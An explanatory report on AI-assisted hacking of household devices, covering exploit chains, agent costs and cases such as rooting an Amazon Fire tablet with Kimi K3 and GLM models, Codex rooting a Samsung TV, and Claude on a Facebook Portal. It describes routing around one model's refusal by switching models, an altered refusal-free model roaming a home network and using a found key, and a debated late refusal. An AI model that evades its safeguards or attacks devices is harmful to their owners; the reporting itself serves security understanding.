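# AI-assisted hacking of consumer devices: what a small API budget buys an attacker

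## How consumer devices are broken into and what an AI model can do

AI-assisted hacking of consumer devices means using a language model to find flaws in household electronics, or to use those flaws to take control of a device. The targets include tablets, televisions, webcams, smart displays and routers. Some owners do this to remove restrictions that the manufacturer built in. Security researchers look for flaws so that makers can fix them. Criminals want to steal the data on a device or add the device to a network of hijacked machines.

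This work used to require long specialist training. AI models that anyone can rent over the internet now do parts of it, sometimes for tens or hundreds of dollars. In one case, gaining full control of an Amazon Fire tablet cost $266. Customers usually rent a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send text to the provider's model and receive text back. An API budget is what the customer pays the provider for this use.

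### Firmware, root and the stages of an attack

Every such device runs firmware, the software the manufacturer installs to operate the hardware. In a light bulb this may be one small program, while in a television or tablet it includes an operating system. *LLMs as Firmware Experts* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a single firmware image (the package that holds a device's software) as hundreds or thousands of programs, scripts, settings and web files. Makers often don't document how these parts depend on one another, so an analyst may have to follow a path across several files to see a flaw. Many of the programs are also compiled into machine instructions and come without readable source code.

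An operating system limits what each program may do. A game on a tablet can save its own files, for example, but it cannot read a banking app's files. System services have wider rights than apps, and the kernel, the core program that manages memory and hardware, runs beneath them. Root is the account with full control of the operating system, and rooting a device means obtaining that account. Manufacturers of consumer devices normally don't give buyers root access. An attacker who obtains it may lose it when the device restarts, because many devices check at startup that their software is the manufacturer's own, and the restart can then undo the attacker's changes.

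A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what the design should forbid. An exploit is a program or procedure that uses a vulnerability to gain control or access. An attacker normally begins by identifying the device's model, firmware version and chips. The attacker then looks for a flaw in that particular software and writes an exploit for it, which usually takes many attempts, since an exploit that works on one firmware version may only crash the next. The attacker must then deliver the exploit, for instance over a cable, in an app or through a web page. Delivery often gives the attacker only a foothold, meaning limited access from which they try to gain more.

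Attackers therefore often need an exploit chain, a sequence of exploits in which each one provides the access the next one needs. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), a review by Google's threat intelligence group, reports that several of the chains discovered in 2025 contained three or more vulnerabilities. One chain against Android phones combined a flaw in the Chrome browser with two in graphics software for Qualcomm chips.

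An AI model that is good at finding vulnerabilities may still be unable to exploit them. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic's staff found their model Claude Opus 4.6 good at identifying vulnerabilities, but its success rate at developing exploits on its own was near zero. Claude Mythos Preview, the newer model in those tests, could do both. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was most worried by the newer model's ability to turn flaws into working pieces of an exploit and also combine the pieces into a complete attack. Finding a vulnerability in a webcam is therefore a much weaker result than taking over the webcam.

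### Three kinds of access

An attacker who has the device in hand can do the most. Someone holding a tablet can press its buttons, plug it into a computer, install apps, open the case and restart it after every crash. An attacker who has joined the home Wi-Fi, or controls another machine on it, is limited to requests the device will answer over that connection. A remote attacker can reach the device from anywhere on the internet.

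The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a public standard for rating the severity of flaws, draws similar lines. Version 4, as reproduced in Docs.rs' *cvss 2.2.0*, assigns a higher severity the more remote the attacker can be, on the assumption that more people can attack across a network than can touch the device. Google Cloud's published definitions also include a "local" category, for an attacker who can already read, write or run things on the system. One version of the scale in CERT/CC's *Attack Vector* groups this kind of access with physical access, so "local" can mean different things in different vulnerability reports.

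A result obtained with one kind of access does not carry over to another, because the exploit starts from a different place. If a researcher installs an app on a tablet and the app uses a flaw in the graphics software to obtain root, the exploit starts with the attacker's code already running on the tablet. Someone in another country would need a second exploit to get that far, or would have to persuade the owner to install the app. Home routers normally refuse connections that nobody inside the house has requested, so a flaw open to everyone on the Wi-Fi may be out of reach from outside. A remote attacker also can't restart a frozen television by hand.

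The inference also fails in the opposite direction, because a flaw that anyone on the internet can reach may give control of only one minor service, with no path from there to root. The harm also differs. When owners root their own tablets, the loser is mostly the manufacturer, whose restrictions no longer hold.

### Unknown flaws, published flaws and the official lists

A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the maker, for which no fix exists. An n-day is a publicly disclosed vulnerability that still works on devices without the fix. Writers define "zero-day" differently. Charrier and colleagues count only flaws that attackers exploited before a patch was public, and they recorded 90 in 2025, including 15 in mobile operating systems. Carlini and colleagues use the word for any undiscovered flaw, including those that their own model found in a laboratory. Because the definitions differ,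 the two kinds of count should not be added together.

Once a flaw is public, it usually receives a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sponsors and the non-profit MITRE Corporation runs. Software vendors, open-source projects, research groups and other authorised bodies assign the numbers, and a published entry needs a description and at least one public reference (CISA, *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*). O'Flaherty (2026), in *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*, reports more than 67,000 new entries by mid-September 2026 and a forecast of 96,000 for the year, and attributes the growth in entries to AI-assisted research.

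Most of these flaws never appear in a confirmed attack. CISA keeps a second list for those that do, the catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, which it began in 2021 according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. A flaw enters this list only if it has a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation in the wild, and a clear remedy, such as an update. In early December 2026 the list held 1,814 entries with a repair deadline, according to 0dayNews' *CISA KEV remediation deadlines*. The deadlines bind US federal agencies but are only advice for households. In June CISA (2026) told the agencies to rank their repairs by risk, and warned that AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and exploitation of the flaw it fixes.

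The rule about evidence matters for AI results in particular because CISA excludes security research and demonstration code, and requires that the attacker acted without the owner's permission. Even a failed attack counts as exploitation if it meets these conditions, but a person who roots their own tablet with a model's help does not put the flaw on the list, however well the exploit works. A flaw's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that it is hard to exploit.

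### Why consumer devices are often old inside

N-days are plentiful in household electronics, partly because many brands ship the same drivers, the software through which an operating system controls a piece of hardware. Companies seldom design the main chip in their devices. They buy it from a specialist, and the drivers come with it. One published flaw can therefore affect tablets, televisions and phones from otherwise unrelated companies. Drivers also tend to have high privileges, which makes them attractive to attackers. Charrier and colleagues describe attacks in 2025 that used flaws in the graphics software for two widely used chip families, Qualcomm's Adreno and Arm's Mali.

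The patch gap is the time between when a fix is published and when it is installed on a given device. Willis (2025), writing for Google's Project Zero, describes an earlier delay, the "upstream patch gap", in which a chip-maker has a fix but the companies that sell the finished products have not yet built it into their updates. He says this delay considerably lengthens the life of a vulnerability. Project Zero now announces that it has reported a flaw within about a week of doing so, without technical details, so that device makers know to expect a fix. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* list was still growing in November 2026.

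Updates eventually stop, and buyers can rarely find out when they will or whether they already have. For *Smart Device Makers' Failure to Provide Updates May Leave You Smarting* (2024), staff of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, examined the manufacturers' web pages for 184 connected products. They found no statement of how long software support would last for 163 of them, or 88.6%. One page promised "lifetime" support for a device whose security updates had ended in 2021. The survey checked whether manufacturers disclosed the support period, not how long it was, so it does not prove that support periods are generally short.

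Attackers did not always target old software. The reason, as Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, is that a flaw in an obscure product has too few victims for an attacker to recoup the cost of finding it. Cheap AI labour can lower that cost.

### What an agent does

A language model by itself only takes in and produces text. To work on a device, it needs a harness, which is software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. With a harness, the model can act as an agent, running tools, reading the results and choosing its next step.

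Carlini and colleagues, for example, placed an open-source program and its source code in an isolated environment with no internet connection, and gave the model a short, general instruction to look for a vulnerability. The model typically read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, and ran the program to test the guess. If the test failed, it revised the guess or added diagnostic tools, and tried again. At the end it reported either that it had found nothing or that it had found a flaw, with a demonstration. The researchers ran many copies of the model in parallel on different files, and had another copy filter out trivial reports.

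This differs from older automatic tools mostly because the agent can revise its approach. Zhang and colleagues note that conventional firmware analysers follow a fixed sequence of steps, whereas an agent can change course after reading an unexpected file. They also note that a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so over a long investigation a single agent loses facts it established early on, such as where a suspicious piece of input came from. Their system, FirmHive, lets agents hand parts of the job to new agents and store findings in a shared memory. It identified 1,802 vulnerabilities in a collection of real firmware images with a precision of 71%, meaning that close to three in ten of its reports were wrong. It found these flaws in files, and an attacker would still have had to exploit them on a device.

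An AI agent has more trouble testing and revising an attack on consumer hardware than on an isolated program on a server. The program restarts in a moment and gives the agent a clear error message, whereas a television may go dark, and somebody then has to unplug it to restart it.

### How the bill arises

Providers charge by the token, a piece of text that is often part of a word. They usually set one price for the tokens that a model reads and a higher one for those that it writes. Take an invented provider that charges $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, and an agent that works for 100 turns. Each turn adds 1,000 tokens to the record of the work, half of them written by the model and half of them output from its tools. Because the model keeps nothing between turns, the harness sends the whole record again every time. The record grows to 100,000 tokens and averages about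 50,000, so the costs are:

- reading: 100 turns × 50,000 tokens = 5 million tokens, or $15.00
- writing: 100 turns × 500 tokens = 50,000 tokens, or $0.75

The run costs $15.75, nearly all of it for rereading the record. A run of 200 turns would cost about $61.50, almost four times as much, because the record is on average twice as long and the harness sends it twice as often. Real bills grow less steeply where providers discount repeated text or the harness shortens the record. Still, an agent that searches for hours costs much more than one told which file to examine.

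### Four questions to ask of every result

Reports of cheap AI hacking are hard to compare unless the reader knows what access the attacker had, what was already public, what work people did and which costs were left out of the total.

It helps to know what access an attacker started with as well as what access they gained. "Root on a smart display" could describe an attack on a device on the attacker's desk with a cable attached, or on a stranger's device over the internet.

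It is harder to establish whether prior publication helped the model. The flaw, its fix or even a finished exploit may have been in its training data, or the model may find them online during the work. Carlini and colleagues turned to zero-days partly because it is difficult to distinguish a new ability from a remembered solution when a test consists of known vulnerabilities. The distinction matters more for predicting what the model could do to a fully updated television than for the owner of an unpatched one, who is exposed either way.

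People can contribute a great deal without writing code, by choosing a promising target, building the harness, restarting the device, recognising a dead end and checking whether a claimed success is real. The skill involved varies widely. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers without formal security training asked Mythos Preview one evening to find a serious flaw and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. This is strong evidence that a novice can get far with such a model, although these novices worked at the company that made it.

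The bill for a successful run tends to leave out the failed ones. If nineteen out of twenty of the hypothetical 100-turn runs found nothing, the one success would have cost $315, not $15.75. Anthropic's figures show the same effect. The run that found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD cost under $50, but it was one of about a thousand runs, which together cost just under $20,000 and also produced several dozen other findings. Carlini and colleagues say that the $50 figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed. An API bill also leaves out the hours people spent, the computer that ran the tools and any devices ruined along the way. Someone who uses an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone with the hardware can download, run and alter, may have no API bill but may still have paid several thousand dollars for the machine.

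## Rooting an Amazon tablet for $266

Eric Pardee, a developer, rooted his Amazon Fire tablet for $266 because he wanted it to stop switching itself off. *Amazon kept shutting down my tablet* describes how he spent five months diagnosing the problem with one AI model, then successfully rooted the tablet with three other models in August 2026. Pardee has worked in technology for twenty years and has a background in information security, though he writes that the most sophisticated thing he did was to prompt a language model.

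### A display that kept switching off

The device is a 2021 Fire HD 10 that he bought new and sealed on eBay in November 2022 for $114.26. He used it only to show the controls for his smart home and kept it plugged in day and night. During the winter of 2025–26, it started to shut down completely, sometimes twice a day. The tablet's log listed software as the cause, so a program with permission to turn the tablet off was doing so.

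He spent months looking for that program with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. After several wrong leads, including a mistaken theory about charging, they disabled five Amazon services that had permission to restart the tablet or turn it off. That worked for a few months. But three more Amazon packages also had permission to restart it, and the operating system blocked him from disabling them. The error message he reproduces names the software update package. He needed root to remove any of the three.

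This is reasonable but inconclusive evidence against Amazon's software. The quiet months after he disabled the five services fit his explanation, but they would also fit a fault that comes and goes.

Nobody had published a way to root this model. Hobbyists on XDA, a forum for people who modify Android devices, had discussed the problem since October 2022, but Amazon had permanently sealed the chip's startup code, and the usual view was that the tablet could not be rooted. Claude had also found no known exploit before its safeguards cut the user off. Claude therefore contributed the diagnosis but did not help write the exploit.

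### Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

On the evening of 13 August he connected the tablet to his computer and opened a harness called opencode. He chose Kimi K3, a model the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released in July, told it that the tablet was his, and asked it to get root access.

He quotes the model's written reasoning about whether to help, which includes the points that rooting one's own device is legal in most jurisdictions and that it differs from breaking into someone else's device remotely. The model then searched for existing methods and gave the same answer Claude had given months earlier, that no known exploit worked on this tablet.

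He didn't accept that, and urged the model to keep looking. The flaw that gave access was CVE-2022-38181, in the driver for Arm's Mali graphics chips. Kimi K3's part of the work took about 30 hours and 621 messages, according to the Japanese news site GIGAZINE, and cost $164.25.

Pardee credits Kimi K3 with finding the exploit and GLM-5.2, a cheaper model from the Chinese company z.ai, with catching fatal bugs in it. GIGAZINE reports that GLM-5.2 also concluded that rooting the tablet would be difficult. The two accounts are compatible, since fatal bugs in an exploit are a good reason to doubt that it will work.

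GLM-5.3, the next version, finished the job. It corrected errors that remained in the earlier work and obtained root after about eight hours.

Kimi K3 at the start and GLM-5.2 later both gave the owner answers that were too pessimistic. A model's statement that a device can't be rooted seems to be weak evidence, at least when it is based on what other people have published. But this case doesn't show that pushing a model usually works, because people who push one for thirty hours and get nothing have little reason to write about it.

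It is also hard to tell how much each model contributed. GLM-5.3 started with a flaw that Kimi K3 had picked out and a review by GLM-5.2, so it may or may not have been able to do the whole job alone. Testing that would mean giving each model the same tablet and starting material, which the owner had no reason to do because he or she only wanted a working display.

### What the $266.15 includes

| Model | Contribution | Cost |
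|---|---|---|
| Claude | Diagnosis over five months | Existing subscription, not counted |
| Kimi K3 | Found the flaw and wrote a first exploit | $164.25 |
| GLM-5.2 | Caught fatal bugs | $21.90 |
| GLM-5.3 | Corrected the remaining errors and obtained root | $80.00 (subscription) |
| **Total** | | **$266.15** |

The total is about 2.3 times what he paid for the tablet. He says he would spend the money again because the project was fun and he learned a lot. Buying another Fire tablet might not have solved his problem, since it would presumably have come with similar protected Amazon packages, but a tablet from another company might have.

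The $266.15 covered only the later work, in which Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 together ran for about 38 hours. Citing it alongside the five months can mislead, because that was how long Claude's diagnosis took, and the bill excludes the diagnosis because he was already paying for a Claude Max plan.

The figure understates the project's full cost because it omits the Claude plan and his own time. If he had sat with the two models for all 38 hours and valued his time at $15 an hour, that would have added $570. He probably spent less time than that, since agents can work unattended, but the months of diagnosis would add to the total. The figure probably overstates the cost of the computing he used, because GLM-5.3 finished on the first day of the $80 subscription and he could use the rest of it for something else.

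Kimi K3 accounts for 62% of the total, at roughly 26 cents a message, partly because the model is expensive. It costs $15 per million tokens written, against $4.40 for GLM-5.2 and $0.87 for another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 (Fortune, 2026). The bill would have been much smaller if DeepSeek's model could have done the same search with the same amount of text, but there is no evidence in this case that it could have.

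A second owner of the same model would not have to pay to find the flaw, since the account names it. They would still need a working exploit and a tablet without Amazon's fix.

### Four years of public information

Man Yue Mo, a security researcher at GitHub, discovered the flaw in 2022. He describes its disclosure in GitHub's *Pwning the all Google phone with a non-Google bug*. The later history comes partly from EIP's *CVE-2022-38181*, an entry in an online catalogue of vulnerabilities and exploits.

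| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 July 2022 | Mo reports the flaw to Google's Android security team, with a working exploit for the Pixel 6 phone |
| 7 October 2022 | Arm releases a corrected driver |
| 25 October 2022 | The CVE entry appears |
| November 2022 | The owner buys his Fire HD 10 |
| January 2023 | Google fixes its Pixel phones, and Mo publishes a detailed write-up |
| 30 March 2023 | CISA adds the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities |
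| June 2024 | Amazon issues its fix, which this tablet lacked |
| 19 February 2026 | By this date EIP has analysed three public exploits, two of them for Amazon Fire TV Cubes |
| 13 August 2026 | Kimi K3 begins work on the tablet |

Although Mo had handed over a working exploit, Google's team rated the flaw as high severity, then reclassified it as "won't fix" and passed the report to Arm because the driver was Arm's. Arm released a fix 87 days after the original report, which GitHub describes as considerably quicker than similar cases on Android. Google's own phones received the fix about three months later. The security bulletin for that update mentioned neither the CVE number nor Google's internal numbers for the bug, so a device maker relying on the bulletin would not have learned of the flaw.

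Amazon released its fix about twenty months after Arm did, and about fourteen months after CISA confirmed that attackers were using the flaw. This delay is an example of the upstream patch gap that Willis describes.

It is less clear why this tablet still lacked the fix in August 2026. The owner's attempts to stop the shutdowns included blocking some of the tablet's internet traffic, which can also block updates. But the shutdowns only started in the winter of 2025–26, about a year and a half after Amazon's fix, so the blocking doesn't obviously explain why the tablet hadn't received the fix before then.

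Other Amazon devices had the same flaw. Two of the exploits target the second- and third-generation Fire TV Cube, a box that connects to a television. EIP rates both as reliable and the third exploit, for Android devices with Mali graphics, as less reliable, although a language model wrote these assessments. EIP doesn't date the exploits, but it analyzed them in February 2026, so all three were public about six months before Kimi K3 started work.

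The news reached a wider audience only in the autumn. *Arm закрыла дыру раньше, чем Amazon открыла продажи* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian report on the third-generation Cube, notes that Arm had fixed the flaw before Amazon began selling the device. Amazon therefore launched the Cube without a fix that already existed. *Amazon Fire TV Cube Rooted Using Four-Year-Old Arm Mali Vulnerability* (Ahmed, 2026) describes the Cube's patch status as unclear, so Amazon's fix of June 2024 doesn't prove that every affected Amazon device is safe.

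In September 2025 Android Authority reported on another exploit by the hobbyist who wrote the two for the Cubes. It worked on Fire tablets and Fire TV devices running version 7 or 8 of Amazon's operating system, and it required a connected computer. It gave the user more rights than an ordinary app but fewer than root, and those rights were lost when the device restarted. Among other things, the user could turn off automatic system updates. People had been publishing partial successes on this family of devices for some time before an AI model was used to attack them.

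### What the models found and what they adapted

None of the models discovered a vulnerability. The flaw was an n-day, with a CVE number, a fix and a detailed public explanation years before Kimi K3 existed. The owner's statement that Kimi K3 "found the exploit" can mean at most that the model recognised an old flaw as usable on a tablet for which nobody had published a root method.

That is still a useful finding, because the CVE entry lists affected versions of Arm's drivers, not tablets. Somebody has to work out which driver a given device contains and whether the manufacturer has fixed it. The hobbyists on XDA had been discussing this model since October 2022, the month the CVE appeared, and in almost four years none of them published a root method based on the CVE.

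Those four years may mean that the job was hard and skilled people had tried and failed, or that few skilled people tried. A 2021 tablet that sells for about $114 offers little reward, and somebody able to write kernel exploits has better-paid uses for the time. The Cube exploits also favour the second explanation, because they show that a capable hobbyist could port an exploit for the flaw to Amazon hardware when he cared about the device. If few skilled people tried, the models mainly supplied cheap, persistent labour on a target that experts had ignored.

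A model trained on the literature about Android exploits would have good reason to start with the graphics driver. Mo notes that ordinary apps can reach such drivers directly, and that five of the seven Android zero-days that defenders caught attackers using in 2021 were in graphics drivers.

It is less clear how much of the exploit was new. Mo had published a complete one for the Pixel 6, and others had published versions for the Fire TV Cubes. The tablet's driver and system differ from those of the other devices, so the models had to adapt whatever they started from. The thirty hours, the fatal bugs and the eight further hours suggest that this took substantial work. It is hard to tell whether the models copied an existing design and adjusted it, or knew only the general idea and wrote the rest. A complete record of the session would help, but it would not show what a model remembered from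 its training.

It is safest to say that the models adapted a public vulnerability to a device that the public exploits did not cover. Taking over a fully updated tablet would be a different achievement, because the models would have to find an unpatched flaw.

### An owner with a cable

The owner had the tablet on his desk, connected to his computer through Android's debugging interface, which lets a computer run programs on the device. The owner must first turn this interface on in the tablet's settings and approve the computer on the tablet's screen. The exploit therefore began with the owner's permission to run commands on the tablet, and he could restart the device whenever an attempt crashed it.

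A stranger on the internet has none of this. The severity score that EIP reproduces for the flaw is 8.8 out of 10 and classifies the attack as working over a network, but all three public exploits need local access. EIP also includes an assessment by CISA that exploitation is active but that attackers cannot easily automate it. The "network" classification doesn't mean that someone in another country could have taken over the tablet with the exploit that the models wrote.

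An attacker could come closer by persuading the owner of an unpatched device to install a malicious app. Mo's exploit for the Pixel 6 needed only an ordinary app. On the Fire tablet, the models started from the debugging connection, which has somewhat different rights, so their exploit would not necessarily work from an app. The flaw is on CISA's list, so it is of interest to criminals or spies.

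The owner also did more than his remark about prompting suggests. He had narrowed the problem to three packages before he asked for root, he chose the harness, and he changed models when one got stuck. His refusal to accept the first answer may well have been the decisive contribution, since the work would otherwise have ended that evening. None of this required him to write an exploit. But a person with twenty years in technology knows that "no known exploit" means only that nobody has published one, whereas a complete beginner might have given up.

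### How far one success goes

The case rests on one person's report about one tablet, but there are good reasons to believe its central claim. The report includes exact costs, the names of the models, the flaw, and wrong turns that a boastful author might have left out. The published exploits for the Fire TV Cubes make the claim more plausible, because they use the same flaw to get root on closely related Amazon hardware. Someone with the same tablet and the same old software could check the result.

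One success is almost no evidence of how often such attempts work. The method might work every time, or it might work for only one owner in five, in which case each success would cost about $1,330 on average at $266 per attempt. The cost also depended on the tablet, which lacked a fix, more than two years old, for a flaw that had been thoroughly explained in public. The same $266 might have achieved nothing on a device without such a flaw.

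### Whether an owner may root a tablet

In the United States, the main legal obstacle is the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which forbids breaking technical locks that control access to copyrighted works, including a tablet's operating system. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses from this ban. The exemptions issued in October 2024, which last until October 2027, allow people to break the locks on smartphones and all-purpose tablets to run lawfully obtained software or to remove software.

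Removing Amazon's protected packages is the kind of use the exemption describes. The exemption excludes devices designed mainly for one type of media, such as dedicated e-readers, but a Fire HD 10 runs many kinds of apps and should qualify as all-purpose. The exemption covers only the act of breaking the lock. The law separately bans distributing tools for that purpose, so rooting one's own tablet is legally safer than distributing a program that does it. The exemption also doesn't permit breaking into somebody else's device.

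An exemption doesn't oblige an AI company to help. Claude's safeguards stopped the owner from continuing a project that US law probably permits, while Kimi K3 went ahead after considering much the same legal point. Neither model could check who owned the tablet. Because Kimi K3 is open-weight, Moonshot also has less control than Anthropic over what people do with its model. However, the model is a 1.56-terabyte download (Willison, 2026), far too large for an ordinary home computer to run.

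## Other attempts on televisions, smart displays, webcams and home networks

Pardee could run commands on his tablet from the start, but Samsung's televisions and Facebook's Portal displays give their owners much less access. A common way into such devices is the web browser, which runs code from every page it opens and is often years out of date because manufacturers don't update it. The browser confines that code, so an attacker who breaks into it still has to gain root access. AI models have helped with both steps, but in the best-documented cases no model completed both on the same device.

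### Televisions, from the browser to root

People could do both before there were AI agents. *Rooting Samsung Q60T Smart TV* (2022), a conference presentation by the security company Synacktiv, describes how the company's researchers entered a Samsung television through flaws in its browser, obtained root access and listened to the room. Samsung had built the browser on an old version of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome. The later cases are interesting for how much of the specialists' work a model took over.

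hdbreaker, in *Pwning Samsung TV Browser*, reports on the first step with a much newer set, a 65-inch model from 2025. The author couldn't easily run their own programs on it and spent a few weekends attacking it with Claude Code. The browser engine dated from late 2023 and still contained a published flaw that Google had since fixed in Chrome. An exploit for the flaw was public too, but it worked only on Windows PCs, and the author estimates that moving it to the television meant redoing about 80% of it. In the end, a web page opened on the television gave the author a command line there, presumably with only the browser's limited rights.

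Claude sped the work up but could not finish it alone. It declined some parts as unsafe, and it made mistakes and followed dead ends that the author had to recognise. The author already knew how to exploit browsers, so the case is weak evidence of what a novice could have done with the same model.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, started where that work stopped. *Codex Hacked a Samsung TV* (Phan, 2026) describes a test by the security company Calif, in partnership with OpenAI, of whether Codex could gain root access to a Samsung television whose browser Calif's staff had already broken into. The version on Calif's blog adds that the television was an older model with an outdated browser and kernel.

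Besides the foothold, Codex received source code that matched the television's firmware, access to a second computer for building programs, and a ready-made tool for running them on the television, which normally accepts only signed software. The staff asked it to find a flaw that existed in the source code, was present on this television and could be reached from the browser, but did not suggest a particular one. Codex compared the code with the running device and identified a driver that let any program do things only the kernel should be able to do. It tested the flaw harmlessly, then wrote an exploit and obtained root.

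Codex needed frequent correction. It mistook another computer for the television, it told the staff to do work it could have done itself, and at one point the television froze. Phan writes that Codex would have gone off track without immediate steering. The report gives neither the hours nor the cost, so it isn't evidence of what an attacker could do on a small budget.

The source code probably helped as much as the corrections did. Several readers raised this objection in campuscodi's Hacker News thread, *Codex Hacked a Samsung TV*, and one called the source code "a pretty big gimme". Without it, Codex would have had to work from machine code, which other readers described as possible but less dependable. However, Samsung had released the source code, so an outside attacker could have had it too.

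A reader claimed in a comment under Calif's post that a fix for the flaw has existed since 2020 and is still available as an update. This is plausible because the television was old and its software outdated, but the comment includes no CVE number, link or name, and Samsung does not appear to have published a notice confirming the fix. If the claim is true, Codex rediscovered an old flaw by reading code from before the fix, and installing the update would have protected owners from this exploit. Otherwise, Codex may have found a zero-day, though still in an old product. Someone with the same television model could settle most of this by installing the latest software and running the exploit again.

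### A Facebook Portal that stayed locked

On a Facebook Portal, Claude gained by itself the kind of foothold that Codex had been given. *The PurrTol* describes an owner's 18 days of work on a first-generation Portal+ from 2018, a 15.6-inch display for video calls. Meta stopped supporting it in 2022, and the owner wanted to install new software and turn it into a cat toy.

Two approaches failed. One needed a signed program that nobody had made public, and the other let Claude run code during startup but not unlock the device. The third went through the browser, using a route that a security researcher had demonstrated on a Portal in 2022. Claude wrote an exploit for a published browser flaw. Ten versions crashed, and the eleventh worked in all four tests.

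Getting root access required a second exploit, this time for the kernel. Claude wrote 19 versions of an exploit for a flaw that the display no longer had. The Portal's stated patch date was August 2019, but Facebook had added at least two later fixes without changing that date. By the project's estimate, the failed attempts used about 300,000 tokens, while checking the kernel first would have used about 8,000. Pardee's tablet, by contrast, lacked a fix that Amazon had released two years earlier. An attacker therefore can't rely on a device's age or stated patch date to know which flaws remain.

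The owner reports 1.53 million tokens and an API cost of $15 to $20, plus about 18 hours of their own time. The token count is Claude's own tally and may well leave out much of the text Claude had to reread, since the project took more than 110 tests on the device over at least ten sessions. The owner also compares these costs with an estimated $10,000 to $40,000 for a human researcher. That comparison overstates the model's advantage, because the human estimate is for a finished job.

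It is also unclear how close the project came to getting root, or whether it ever would have. The owner estimates that it is 85% complete and that the rest would cost another $2 to $4. But no version of the kernel exploit had worked, and according to the same account, the biggest obstacle was the exploit's dependence on exact timing. Somebody also had to handle the display for every test.

On 13 March 2026, the eighteenth day, the owner asked Claude to combine two pieces of work it had already done. Claude refused, arguing that the techniques would transfer directly to attacks on other people's devices. The owner explained that the display was their own and that Meta had abandoned it. Claude refused again and suggested, among other things, that they check whether Meta had an unlocking programme. The project's 30 journal entries record no earlier hesitation. The owner fairly objects that Claude's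 argument had already applied to the work for a week.

The argument itself was reasonable, though. The exploit's first stage reached the Portal over Wi-Fi, even though the owner says the exploit requires physical access. Other displays running the same software would presumably be vulnerable to it too. After the late refusal, the owner had a working browser exploit but still couldn't use the display.

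### Peripherals with few locks

Many devices attached to a computer have so little protection that an attacker barely needs an exploit. In *Everything I own, owned*, Schlarp describes spending two weeks of evenings examining five such devices of his own with Claude Opus 5. TechRadar identifies him as an Amazon security engineer. For each device, he collected the manufacturer's firmware and update program, gave Claude access to both and usually to the device itself, and asked for a complete account of how it worked, including any hidden functions.

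| Device | Model's working time | Owner's prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insta360 Link webcam | 3.7 hours | 33 | The activity light stays off while the camera records |
| ASUS PG42UQ monitor | 1.2 hours | 13 | Claude found how to remove an annoying warning, but the owner has not installed the change |
| Shure MV7 microphone | 4.2 hours | 32 | The mute light can show the wrong state |
| Elgato Cam Link 4K video adapter | 1.5 hours | 10 | A working replacement for the maker's update program |
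| Elgato Key Light Mini lamp | 2.4 hours | 10 | The lamp accepts firmware that Elgato did not sign |

The total is about 13 hours and 98 prompts, including one-word messages telling Claude to continue. Schlarp started the work on the video adapter before going to bed and found it finished in the morning. He doesn't say what any of it cost.

The first four devices in the table had no real protection against altered firmware, because they did not check for a digital signature showing that it came from the manufacturer. Claude's main job was therefore reverse engineering, or working out how a product functions without its maker's documents. This is slow work for a person, which is probably why few people had bothered to do it for any given webcam or microphone. The account mentions no published flaw in any of the five devices, so these results seem to have depended less on earlier disclosures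 than the result on Pardee's tablet did. Switching off a webcam's light was not a new idea, however, and Schlarp refers to an earlier attack that did the same.

The lamp was the only one of the five devices that connected over Wi-Fi or checked signatures. Claude found that anyone on the same network could switch the check off, and Schlarp confirmed this by installing firmware with a small, harmless change. The other four devices were attached to his computer by cable. An attacker could alter the webcam without touching it, but would first need to run a program on the owner's computer. The owner might still notice the camera recording with its light off, because its head visibly tilts down when it isn't recording.

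Schlarp shared his findings with the vendors. He concludes that people should now assume any attached device could carry malicious firmware. The five cases support a narrower conclusion, that the reverse engineering has become cheap for someone like him. He chose the goals, and as a security professional he could tell a real result from a mistaken one.

An owner investigating their own device can also gain access to other people's. Lichtenberg (2026) describes how Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller and used an AI coding assistant to work out how it communicated with DJI's servers. The servers then treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, and he could view live pictures from their cameras. Tom's Hardware gives the number as around 6,700 and names the assistant as Claude Code.

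Azdoufal says he did not break into anything and used only his own vacuum's access credentials. The flaw was in DJI's servers, which did not check whose vacuum he was asking about. He only wanted a better remote control, and Claude Code made the communication between the vacuum and the server readable to him. That was enough to give him access from anywhere on the internet, although nobody had written an exploit for the vacuum.

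### A journalist's home network

An attacker who is already inside a home network may not need an exploit either. Will Knight, who writes WIRED's AI newsletter, tested this in September 2026 by letting an agent act freely on his own network for a few days. He used a version of GLM-5.3 that a startup had altered to stop it refusing requests, and says access to such models costs as little as a pizza.

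The agent found about a dozen pieces of hardware. Anyone on the network could log in to the printer, and anyone could see what the stereo had last played and change the music or volume. Several smart devices needed firmware updates. These are mostly configuration and maintenance faults, and ordinary network scanners can find many of them too. Knight does not report that the agent took over any device through its outdated firmware.

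The agent first judged Knight's Linux computer fairly secure, and it failed to log in by guessing a few obvious passwords. It then found a cryptographic key on the machine Knight was working from, used it to log in to the Linux computer without a password, and began looking for a way to obtain root access. This depended on where the agent was running, since a visitor who had only joined the Wi-Fi would not have had the key. But criminals often do start from an infected computer, so the situation isn't far-fetched.

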